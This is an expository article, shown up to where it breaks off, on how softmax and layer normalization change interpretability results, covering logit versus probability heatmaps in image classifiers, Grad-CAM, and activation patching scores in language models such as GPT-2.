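# How softmax and layer normalization change interpretability results

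## What softmax and layer normalization do, and what interpretability methods measure

Interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. They look for which parts of the input mattered for an output, which internal components produced it, and what information a given layer holds. They mostly do this by measuring a number in the network, often after changing another number. Nearly all modern language models also rescale their numbers as they run, using softmax and layer normalization. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive shares that sum to one. Layer normalization divides a vector of activations (the numbers a layer produces for a given input) by its own spread.

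Softmax and layer normalization are both normalizers, meaning that they divide a set of values by a quantity computed from those same values. Because of this division, a large change before a normalizer can be tiny after it, and a value can change only because others in the set did. An interpretability result can therefore depend on whether the researcher measured before the normalizer, after it, or with its divisor held fixed. Sometimes the choice flips a sign or a ranking, sometimes it only changes a size, and sometimes it makes no difference. Most of this can be explained with a few lines of algebra and a rough picture of the network.

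### From tokens to probabilities

Current language models are built on the transformer architecture. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the common generative version in detail. This version takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first looks up a vector for each token. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each token position then has a running sum, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it.

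A layer contains two blocks. The first, the attention block, moves information between positions using several attention heads. Each head computes an attention score for every position up to and including the current one by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of those positions. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted average of the "value" vectors at those positions, and adds a linear transformation of that average to the stream. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block), works on one position at a time. It multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

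Because everything enters by addition, the stream before the final step is a plain sum:

$$x = \text{embedding} + \sum \text{attention head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}.$$

Wang (2026) stresses in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that the stream at any depth is exactly the sum of contributions from identifiable earlier components. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax therefore occurs once inside every attention head and once at the output.

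Without softmax and layer normalization, much of interpretability would be simple addition. Each component's contribution to the logits would be its output times $W_U$, and these contributions would sum to the logits.

### Softmax

For scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$, softmax computes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every score multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. Logits therefore have no absolute zero point, and a component that raises them all equally has no effect on the prediction, even if it adds a lot to the right answer's logit. For this reason, the interpretability library TransformerLens has an option, described in the documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, that subtracts the mean from the unembedding weights. This changes the logits but not the probabilities, and it removes components that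 "just add something to every logit".

Some models also cap the scores before applying the softmax. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a soft cap that replaces each score $z$ with $s \tanh(z/s)$, where $s$ is 50 in the attention layers and 30 at the output. A constant added to every score still cancels in the softmax if it is added after the cap, but generally not if it is added before, because the tanh compresses large scores more than small ones.

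Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Dividing one probability by another gives $p_i/p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$, so the logit difference between two answers is the logarithm of the odds between them, regardless of the other tokens' logits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses the logit difference between two candidate names as its main measure for this reason.

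The individual shares are less well behaved. Differentiating softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i p_j \quad (j \neq i).$$

The second expression is always negative, so raising any one logit lowers every other probability. A probability can therefore rise because its own logit went up or because another logit went down, and we can't determine which from the probability alone. The first expression approaches zero as $p_i$ approaches 0 or 1. Softmax is then saturated, meaning that even a sizeable change in a logit barely changes the probability.

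A two-class example shows how much this matters. Let $z$ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, so the right answer's probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a component adds exactly 2 to $z$ on each of three inputs.

| Log-odds | Probability | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −3 | 0.7% to 4.7% | 4 points | 1.96 |
| −1 to 1 | 26.9% to 73.1% | 46 points | 1.00 |
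| 5 to 7 | 99.3% to 99.9% | 0.6 points | 0.006 |

The component did the same thing in each row, but when scored by probability, it looks about eleven times as important in the middle row as in the first, and close to irrelevant in the last. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example, in which adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

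Taking the logarithm of the probability fixes the problem only when the answer is unlikely. The value in the last column is then 1.96, close to the true 2, but it drops sharply once the model is confident. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which going from 99% to 99.9999% adds only 0.01 to the log-probability, although the odds improve ten-thousandfold, from about a hundred to one to about a million to one.

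Probability is a suitable measure of how often the model will output a certain token, and the changes of 46 points and 0.6 points both describe that correctly. But a researcher can go wrong by treating the size of a probability change as the size of a component's contribution.

Softmax also acts on the attention scores inside each attention head, with the same consequences. A head that already puts 99% of its weight on one token is saturated, so a modest change in its scores barely changes its weights. Because the weights sum to one, adding a constant vector to every value adds that same vector to the weighted average, whatever the head attends to. TransformerLens uses this to combine the heads' constant value offsets into a single offset for the whole attention block.

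### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the second normalizer to speed up and stabilize training. In its usual form, LayerNorm maps a vector $x$ with $d$ entries to

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and offset, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The model computes the mean $\mu$ and the normalization factor $\sigma$ from the vector being normalized, so each token position has its own values at each normalization step.

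*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes layer normalization geometrically. Subtracting the mean removes the part of $x$ that points along the all-ones vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Dividing by $\sigma$ then sets the length of what remains to $\sqrt{d}$. Before the learned scale and offset are applied, every output therefore lies on the same sphere and keeps only the direction of the centred vector.

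Most recent language models skip the first of these steps. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, conjectured that centring was dispensable and proposed RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r} \odot \gamma, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}.$$

According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), the Llama family and most other openly released language models since 2023 use RMSNorm, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. Leaving out the centring step seems to do little harm. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the angle averaged 90 degrees before any normalization, so centring had almost nothing to remove. In models they trained themselves, randomly chosen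 directions gave the same 90 degrees, which suggests that the all-ones direction is not special.

For interpretability, the placement of the normalizer matters more than the choice between the two formulas. The original transformer and BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, used "post-norm", $\text{LN}(x + f(x))$, where $f$ is an attention or MLP block. Current models mostly use "pre-norm", $x + f(\text{LN}(x))$, with one more normalization after the last layer. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) attributes the change to exploding gradients, which made post-norm models unstable to train. In a pre-norm model, the residual path bypasses normalization entirely (*Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, 2026), so the running sum above is exact. BERT normalizes the residual path itself, so each block's output also rescales everything that earlier blocks contributed.

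Newer designs mix the two. Gemma 2 applies RMSNorm to both the input and the output of every block. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes how OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced the normalization of block inputs with post-norm and a separate normalization of queries and keys. A method that assumes pre-norm may need changes to run correctly on either family.

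### What folds into the weights and what does not

Three of LayerNorm's four operations are harmless to an analyst, because they are linear or constant. In a pre-norm model a linear layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ always follows the normalizer. Centring is multiplication by a fixed matrix $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ is multiplication by a diagonal matrix. So

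$$W\left(\gamma \odot \frac{Cx}{\sigma(x)} + \beta\right) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\underbrace{W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C}_{W'}\,x \;+\; \underbrace{W\beta + b}_{b'}.$$

An analyst can compute $W'$ and $b'$ once and substitute them for the original weights, which simplifies the normalizer without changing the model's outputs. This is called "folding". An analyst can also fold the centring into the preceding layers. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) gives an exact method for turning a LayerNorm that directly follows a linear layer into an RMSNorm this way.

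The factor $1/\sigma(x)$ cannot be folded into a fixed matrix, because doubling $x$ doubles a matrix's output but leaves the normalizer's output unchanged. Batch normalization, an older method, can be folded in completely because its mean and spread are computed from the training data and are constants at run time. Elhage and colleagues (2021), writing in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, set layer normalization aside, noting that it merges into adjacent weights "up to a variable scaling", namely by $1/\sigma(x)$.

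Multiplying the raw stream by the raw weights leaves out the learned scale $\gamma$, which has structure of its own. Folding $\gamma$ into the weights includes it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined 16 pretrained models from nine families and found that the scales in front of the MLP blocks mostly change systematically with depth, in both size and direction; Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma were exceptions. The same entry of the stream can therefore be scaled up more in one layer than in another before the model applies any weight matrix.

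Software differs on whether it folds layer normalization into the weights by default, so two researchers can read "the weights of head 5" from the same model and get different matrices. For years, TransformerLens did this folding when it loaded a model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that version 3.0, released in April 2026, deprecated the old model class in favour of one that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for them to be processed.

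### One factor for the whole stream

Multiplying $x$ by any positive number multiplies both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same number, so the output doesn't change, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$. RMSNorm has the same property. LayerNorm also cancels a constant added to every entry, but RMSNorm does not. Softmax similarly cancels a common multiple of the quantities it divides. Those quantities are exponentials, so multiplying them all by the same positive number is equivalent to adding a constant to the scores.

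The blocks of a pre-norm model therefore receive the direction of the residual stream but not its length. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* calls this "layernorm blindness" and points out that a block cannot scale its output to match a long stream, so its contribution may be too small to matter. The stream tends to get longer with depth, as Gupta and colleagues note, because each layer adds more vectors. An output of a given size then changes the stream's direction less in a late layer than in an early one.

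Normalization also lets one component change the size of another's contribution, even when the two are unrelated. For example, if component A contributes $(3, 0)$ to a two-entry residual stream and component B contributes $(0, 4)$, the stream is $(3, 4)$ and its root mean square is about 3.54. RMSNorm (leaving out $\gamma$) turns this into $(0.85, 1.13)$. If B doubles its output to $(0, 8)$, the root mean square rises to 6.04 and the normalized stream becomes $(0.50, 1.32)$. Doubling B's output therefore raises B's entry by only 17% and lowers A's by about 40%, even though A's output is unchanged.

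Through the shared factor, each component affects almost every component after it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, name this as one of the main obstacles layer normalization creates for interpretability. In a real model, one component is usually a small part of the stream, and its effect on the factor can be small too. The size of that effect varies with the component and the model, so it has to be measured.

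### The methods and where they measure

Attribution methods assign each input or component a share of the credit for an output. A common score is gradient × input, which multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to it. In a transformer, direct logit attribution divides a component's output by the final normalization factor from the actual run, then multiplies the result by the unembedding column of the chosen token.

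Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on a different input and records how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one block's activations from the second run into the first moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that block carries information about the landmark. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its output on an unrelated input.

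Probing tests what information a model's activations contain. A researcher trains a probe, which is a small and usually linear classifier, to predict some property of the input, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the activations. A steering vector is a fixed direction in activation space, like the weights of a linear probe. The researcher adds it to the activations while the model runs to try to change the model's behaviour in a chosen way.

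Any of these methods can measure a component before the normalizer, after it, or with the normalizer frozen. In the two-component stream, A's contribution before the normalizer is 3 whether or not B doubles. After the normalizer, doubling B lowers A from 0.85 to 0.50. Freezing the normalizer means keeping the divisor at 3.54 from the first run while B doubles, so A stays at 0.85 and B goes from 1.13 to 2.26. The difference between the frozen and recomputed values is the part of the change that the normalizer caused.

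Researchers freeze the LayerNorm divisor $\sigma$ so that components' contributions add up again. Ferrando and colleagues point out that LayerNorm becomes a matrix multiplication plus an offset once $\sigma$ is treated as a constant. Similarly, with the attention weights held fixed, a head's output is linear in the value vectors. But the analysis then describes a slightly different network, one in which B could double without any effect on A. The two networks nearly agree when a change is small relative to the norm of the residual stream, but they may differ when an ablation is large or a component works mainly by changing the divisor.

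At the output, researchers usually measure either a logit or the probability that softmax produces. They can train a probe on either the raw residual stream vector, whose length varies from token to token, or the normalized vector that the next block receives. In a pre-norm model, a steering vector is added before the next normalizer, so the same steering vector changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one.

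## Image heatmaps computed from scores before and after softmax

Like a language model, an image classifier ends in a softmax, with one logit for each class. To see which part of a picture mattered for a class, researchers often differentiate that class's score with respect to the pixels or activations inside the network, then draw the result over the picture as a heatmap. The score can be either the logit or the probability, and the two resulting heatmaps can highlight different objects.

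### Gradient maps and Grad-CAM

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed heatmaps from the logit, the class score before softmax. Near a given image, a class's logit is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, and the gradient of the logit gives the weights. They used the size of each weight to measure how much that pixel mattered. Each pixel has three colour channels, so they took the absolute value of the gradient in each channel and kept the largest.

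Their reason for preferring the logit comes from another part of the paper, where they generated images that maximize a class's score. An optimizer can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' logits, without making the image look more like the class. When they tried maximizing the probability, the results were "not visually prominent". This is a good reason to use the logit for drawing a typical dog, but a weaker one for explaining why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog", because the low logits for "cat" and "wolf" are part of the explanation.

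Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017, is now one of the most popular heatmap methods. It uses a late convolutional layer, which has many channels. Each channel is a coarse grid of activations with the same layout as the picture. Writing $A^m$ for the grid of channel $m$ and $N$ for the number of grid positions, the heatmap for class $c$ is

$$E_c = \sum_m w_m A^m, \qquad w_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}.$$

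A channel gets a large weight if raising its activations raises the logit. The usual version then sets negative entries of the map to zero.

Implementations don't always use the score a method was designed for. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found Grad-CAM implementations that differentiate the probability instead of the logit. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, report that people often apply methods designed for probabilities to logits, including in the popular tools Captum and TorchRay, because PyTorch classifiers usually come without the final softmax.

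### The gradient of a class probability

The gradient of a probability follows from the softmax derivatives and the chain rule. Here $\nabla$ means the gradient with respect to the pixels or activations of interest:

$$\nabla p_c = \sum_k \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k}\nabla z_k = p_c(1-p_c)\nabla z_c - \sum_{k\neq c} p_c\,p_k \nabla z_k.$$

The probabilities sum to one, so $1-p_c$ is the sum of all the other $p_k$. Substituting this gives

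$$\nabla p_c = p_c\sum_k p_k\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k).$$

The probability gradient is thus contrastive. A pixel counts only if it affects the logit of class $c$ differently from the logits of other classes, with more likely classes weighted more heavily. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 39% and "bus" 1%. Pixel A raises the cat and dog logits by 2 each per unit of brightness, and pixel B raises only the cat logit, by 1. The logit gradient for "cat" is 2 at A and 1 at B, so a logit map ranks A first. The probability gradient is 0.012 at A and 0.24 at B, so a probability map ranks B first, by a factor of 20.

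The formula also shows when the gradient vanishes. Dividing each competing class's probability by their total gives weights $\alpha_k = p_k/(1-p_c)$ that sum to one. Then

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,D_c, \qquad D_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_{k\neq c}\alpha_k\nabla z_k.$$

$D_c$ compares the class with a weighted average of the other classes. The factor multiplying $D_c$ is the derivative of softmax, so it approaches zero when softmax saturates. When the class has a probability of 99.9%, the factor is about 0.001.

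The gradient of the log-probability is $\nabla p_c/p_c = (1-p_c)D_c$, so the log-probability saturates only for confident predictions. The gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, is exactly $D_c$, so the log-odds do not saturate at either end. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes this comparison for tracing a language model's predictions back to its training documents. In that task, the usual cross-entropy loss suppresses the signal from confidently predicted tokens by the factor $1-p_c$, while a loss based on the log-odds preserves it.

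| Score | Gradient | Does softmax make it vanish? | Does adding one term to every logit change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $\nabla z_c$ | No | Yes |
| Probability | $p_c(1-p_c)D_c$ | When $p_c$ is near 0 or 1 | No |
| Log-probability | $(1-p_c)D_c$ | When $p_c$ is near 1 | No |
| Log-odds | $D_c$ | No | No |

For a single picture, the last three gradients differ only by a positive factor. Software usually rescales a heatmap before drawing it, so the three heatmaps should look alike. When Lerma and Lucas switched from probabilities to log-probabilities on VGG19, a standard convolutional network, the Grad-CAM map barely changed, but the map from their own method, RSI Grad-CAM, did change. RSI Grad-CAM adds up gradients from a series of images between a blank baseline and the picture. The class probability varies along that series, so the choice of score changes how much each image contributes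 to the sum.

### Changing the heatmap without changing the predictions

The last column of the table follows from shift invariance, which means that softmax cancels anything added equally to every logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, used this to build a network whose logit heatmaps are misleading. They took a VGG19 trained on ImageNet, summed the activations of all channels at the upper left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. The added term varies between pictures but is the same for every class, so the altered network gives exactly the same probabilities as the original for any picture.

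They then computed Grad-CAM maps for several examples, including a soccer ball, a maze pattern on grass and a dog. In the original network, the maps highlighted the relevant objects. In the altered network, the logit maps moved to the upper left corner regardless of the image or class, while the probability maps did not change. Softmax accounts for the entire difference, since the two networks have identical outputs after it.

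The algebra shows that the probability maps must stay the same and that the logit maps can change, so the few examples are enough to establish the vulnerability. It is harder to explain exactly where the distortion appears. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the whole grid, so by the formula above, the added term should raise all channel weights equally and brighten every area with high total activation. A method that multiplies gradients and activations position by position would instead single out the corner.

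Training would not remove the added term. The loss depends on the probabilities, which the term does not change, so its derivative with respect to the term is zero. Lerma and Lucas note that training the altered network from scratch, with the same starting weights, would produce the same final weights as training the original. They also distinguish their result from a "Clever Hans" effect, in which a classifier relies on something irrelevant, such as a watermark on photographs of horses. In that case, a heatmap that highlights the watermark is correct and reveals a fault in the classifier. The altered VGG19 has no such fault, but its heatmap is wrong.

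Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, had already made this argument about gradients in general. Adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradient of the loss unchanged, but adds $\nabla g$ to every logit gradient. Since $g$ is arbitrary, a logit gradient can be given any structure. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own" and advise practitioners to avoid tools based on them. They also recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the effect on probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

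Even so, logit heatmaps from ordinary networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier implicitly learns what pictures of each class look like. If one treats the exponential of a logit as an unnormalized probability of the picture, the logit gradient points towards pictures that are more typical of the class. They tested this with 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one network with an extra objective that brought this implicit model closer to the real images, and another with an objective that did the opposite. They then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked as least relevant and measured accuracy. The first network's maps were among the best at identifying irrelevant pixels, and the second's were the worst. The first network's maps even explained an ordinary network better than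 that network's own gradients did. A logit map may therefore partly show what a class looks like, rather than what separates it from other classes.

Gradients of the loss can also change by a large amount when the loss itself hardly changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss. The ripple does change the output probabilities slightly, whereas adding the same term to all the logits does not change them at all.

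Wang and Wang took one species' Grad-CAM map from an unaltered classifier for 200 bird species and subtracted the plain average of the maps for the other 199. This cancels any shared term, but in the pictures they show, the result looked almost the same as the original map. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) reports the same result. The shared term was apparently small in these networks, so the altered VGG19 is better evidence of what can happen than of what is typical.

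One way to remove the ambiguity is to avoid softmax when making the heatmap. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) keeps a frozen softmax classifier to predict the class and adds a sigmoid branch for the heatmap. A sigmoid turns each class's logit into a probability separately, so adding a constant to every logit does change its outputs.

### Subtracting the maps of competing classes

In ordinary networks, the difference between logit maps and probability maps comes mainly from the likeliest competing classes. Grad-CAM only averages gradients and adds them up, so the formula for $\nabla p_c$ carries over to whole heatmaps. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, states this as a theorem:

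$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c\sum_{k\neq c}p_k\,\big(E_c^{\text{logit}} - E_k^{\text{logit}}\big).$$

The theorem applies to the maps before negative entries are set to zero. Wang and Wang had proved an equivalent result in 2022 for Grad-CAM and several related methods.

Cai illustrates this with a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, classified by ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the boxer. The probability map does not, because the subtraction removes areas that support "boxer" at least as strongly. Cai calls the logit map incorrect, arguing that keeping the highlighted area should raise the probability of "tiger cat", and keeping the dog might lower it. But the dog could be raising the "tiger cat" logit, for instance through its fur. The logit map would then correctly show what raises that logit, but would be misleading about the choice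 between the two animals.

Wang and Wang give a similar example in which a classifier is given an image of a black-footed albatross but assigns 73% probability to "northern fulmar" and 22% to "albatross". They blurred the pixels that each albatross map marked as negative, which should have made "albatross" more likely. Its probability rose to 84% when they used the probability map but fell below 5% when they used the logit map. The logit maps for the two species were similar and mostly covered the bird, so they contained little information about how the classifier distinguished them.

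They repeated the test on five datasets of birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars, using only pictures where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. They kept the areas that the map marked as positive for that second class, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. For Grad-CAM on the bird pictures, the share rose from 0.29 to 0.41 with logit maps and to 0.78 with probability maps. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced this closely, with a rise from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit maps and to 0.76 with probability maps. However, their heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, probably because of undocumented differences in how the maps were drawn.

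Eriksson and colleagues also argue that the result is expected, since the test measures probability and one of the two maps is the gradient of the probability. This is supported by a related experiment, in which nudging pixels along the logit gradient mainly raised the logit, while nudging them along the probability gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. The tests therefore show that the two scores need different explanations, but they can't show which score a user should want explained.

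The advantage of probability maps also depends on a second class having a substantial probability. When Eriksson and colleagues used only bird pictures whose second class had a probability below 10%, the top class averaged 98.5%. Keeping the positive areas and blurring the rest left that average at 98.1% with logit maps and 97.9% with probability maps. The many unlikely classes seem to cancel out in the weighted average, leaving the target's own logit map. Probability maps were still slightly better for finding negative areas.

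### Which score suits which method

The main argument for using logits is that their gradients do not vanish when the classifier is confident. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 classifies an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability $p_c$ above $1-10^{-15}$. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not. Cai attributes this to the vanishing gradient, but rounding is a more likely cause, because Cai rescales every map before drawing it, so a small gradient alone should not matter. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most software uses, such a probability is stored as exactly 1, so the computed value of $1-p_c$ is zero and the gradient of the axolotl logit contributes nothing to the gradient of the probability.

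Cai's remedy, ReST, differentiates the sum of the logit and the log-probability. This highlights the axolotl and leaves out the boxer in the earlier picture. Cai compared the three scores for Grad-CAM on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ResNet-18 and the predicted class. When only the highlighted areas remained, the class probability dropped by an average of 30% with logit maps, 33% with probability maps and about 19% with ReST. Logits did slightly better than probabilities, even though the test measured probability. ReST's large lead is harder to interpret because its maps were brighter overall and so kept more of the picture. ReST also contains the logit, so a term added to every logit can still affect it. The log-odds would avoid both problems.

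Methods that follow a path have another way round saturation. Integrated Gradients, the best known, starts from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and averages gradients on the way to the actual picture $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

The attributions sum to $p_c(x) - p_c(x')$. If the probability is much higher at the picture $x$ than at the baseline $x'$, it must rise somewhere along the path between them, and the integral includes that rise even if the probability is flat at the picture.

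Lerma and Lucas generally favour computing heatmaps from probabilities, because networks with identical outputs then get identical heatmaps. They recommend probabilities for Integrated Gradients and RSI Grad-CAM, but say logits may work better for Grad-CAM and related methods, which use the gradient at a single point and can suffer from vanishing gradients.

Later tests of this advice gave conflicting results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) supports it for path methods. Switching its method from probabilities to logits lowered DiffID, a score based on inserting and deleting highlighted pixels, in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers. The average drop was 0.129, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the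 opposite pattern in classifiers with an implanted trigger. Methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities and path methods with logits, while the results for plain gradients fluctuated. The two studies measure success differently, and a map that locates an implanted trigger well may not be the one that best predicts how the class probability will change.

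## Activation patching scored by probability or by logit difference

The choice between logits and probabilities also matters for activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023) scored the same patches both ways in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The choice of score changed which part of a prompt appeared to matter most and which attention heads appeared to take part in a task.

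### Three runs and four scores

Patching starts from two prompts with different answers. The clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the right answer $r$ = "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer $r'$ = "Rome". The researcher then runs the model three times:

1. The clean run uses the clean prompt, and the researcher stores its activations.
2. The corrupted run uses the corrupted prompt and gives a baseline output.
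3. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda call copying in this direction "denoising". The reverse, "noising", copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer, and noising tests whether the activation is needed to produce that answer.

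Several metrics score how far a patch moves the output from Rome towards Paris. Below, cl, co and pa stand for the clean, corrupted and patched runs, $P$ is the whole output distribution, and $\text{LD} = z_r - z_{r'}$ is the logit difference.

| Score | Effect of a patch |
|---|---|
| Probability | $p_{pa}(r) - p_{co}(r)$ |
| Log-probability | $\log p_{pa}(r) - \log p_{co}(r)$ |
| Logit difference | $(\text{LD}_{pa} - \text{LD}_{co})\,/\,(\text{LD}_{cl} - \text{LD}_{co})$ |
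| KL divergence | $D(P_{cl}\parallel P_{co}) - D(P_{cl}\parallel P_{pa})$ |

Dividing the logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs rescales it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \log(P_i/Q_i)$, compares two distributions over the whole vocabulary and is zero only if they are identical. Substituting this definition into the last row gives $\sum_i p_{cl}(i)\,[\log p_{pa}(i) - \log p_{co}(i)]$. The KL score is therefore the average change in log-probability, weighted by each token's clean-run probability.

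All four scores come from the same three runs, so any disagreement between them comes from the scoring. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appeared as a jump in probability, and the log-probability levelled off afterwards. The right answer's rank had already jumped around layer 15. Someone looking for the layer where the model recalls Paris could therefore get a different answer from each score.

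### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that language models recall facts in their middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject (for example, the end of "Eiffel Tower"). They corrupted prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings and scored patches by probability.

Zhang and Nanda retested this on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They used Gaussian noise and token replacement, which swaps the subject for another, as in the Colosseum example. They patched the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time, at every token position. Then they summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

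| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, the last subject token has the largest effect on either score, but its effect is more than four times the next largest by probability and only about a fifth larger by logit difference. With Gaussian noise, the last subject token has the larger total effect by probability but the smaller one by logit difference. It also ranks first by probability with other window sizes and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

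Zhang and Nanda don't explain this gap, but the shape of softmax probably accounts for much of it. On these prompts, the average logit difference in the clean run is 6.85. Each prompt in a pair serves once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one, so a corrupted run starts at around −6.85. Suppose all the probability falls on the two answers, and one patch adds 3 to the logit difference while another adds 8. The first raises the right answer's probability from 0.1% to 2%, and the second raises it to 76%. The second effect is 2.7 times as large by logit difference but about 38 times as large by probability. As with the component that always added 2 to the log-odds, the baseline determines how much a contribution changes the probability. A position with a few large effects will therefore score higher by probability than a position with many small ones.

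Switching from probability to logit difference removes the softmax, but it also adds a comparison with a particular wrong answer. Corrupting a prompt with noise does not determine a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the paired prompt. That choice could account for some of the drop from 1.74 to 0.77. The log-odds of the right answer against all other tokens would have isolated the effect of the softmax.

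Softmax can also make a group of layers look more important than their separate effects would suggest. With noise corruption and probability as the score, patching 3, 5 or 10 adjacent layers together gave a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times as high as the sum of their individual effects. Softmax could produce this even if the layers' contributions to the logits simply added up, since several small changes in the logits can together reach the steep part of the softmax curve. But it can't be the only cause, because joint patching typically gave peaks at least 20% higher across the scores and corruption methods tested. The layers probably also interact, for example when several of them jointly perform one step of the computation.

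### Heads that lower the right answer

The second main test was indirect object identification, a task that Kevin Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in 2022. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues identified a circuit, or set of components that together carry out this task. It includes three "name mover" heads, which attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" and raise its logit, and two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), which lower it.

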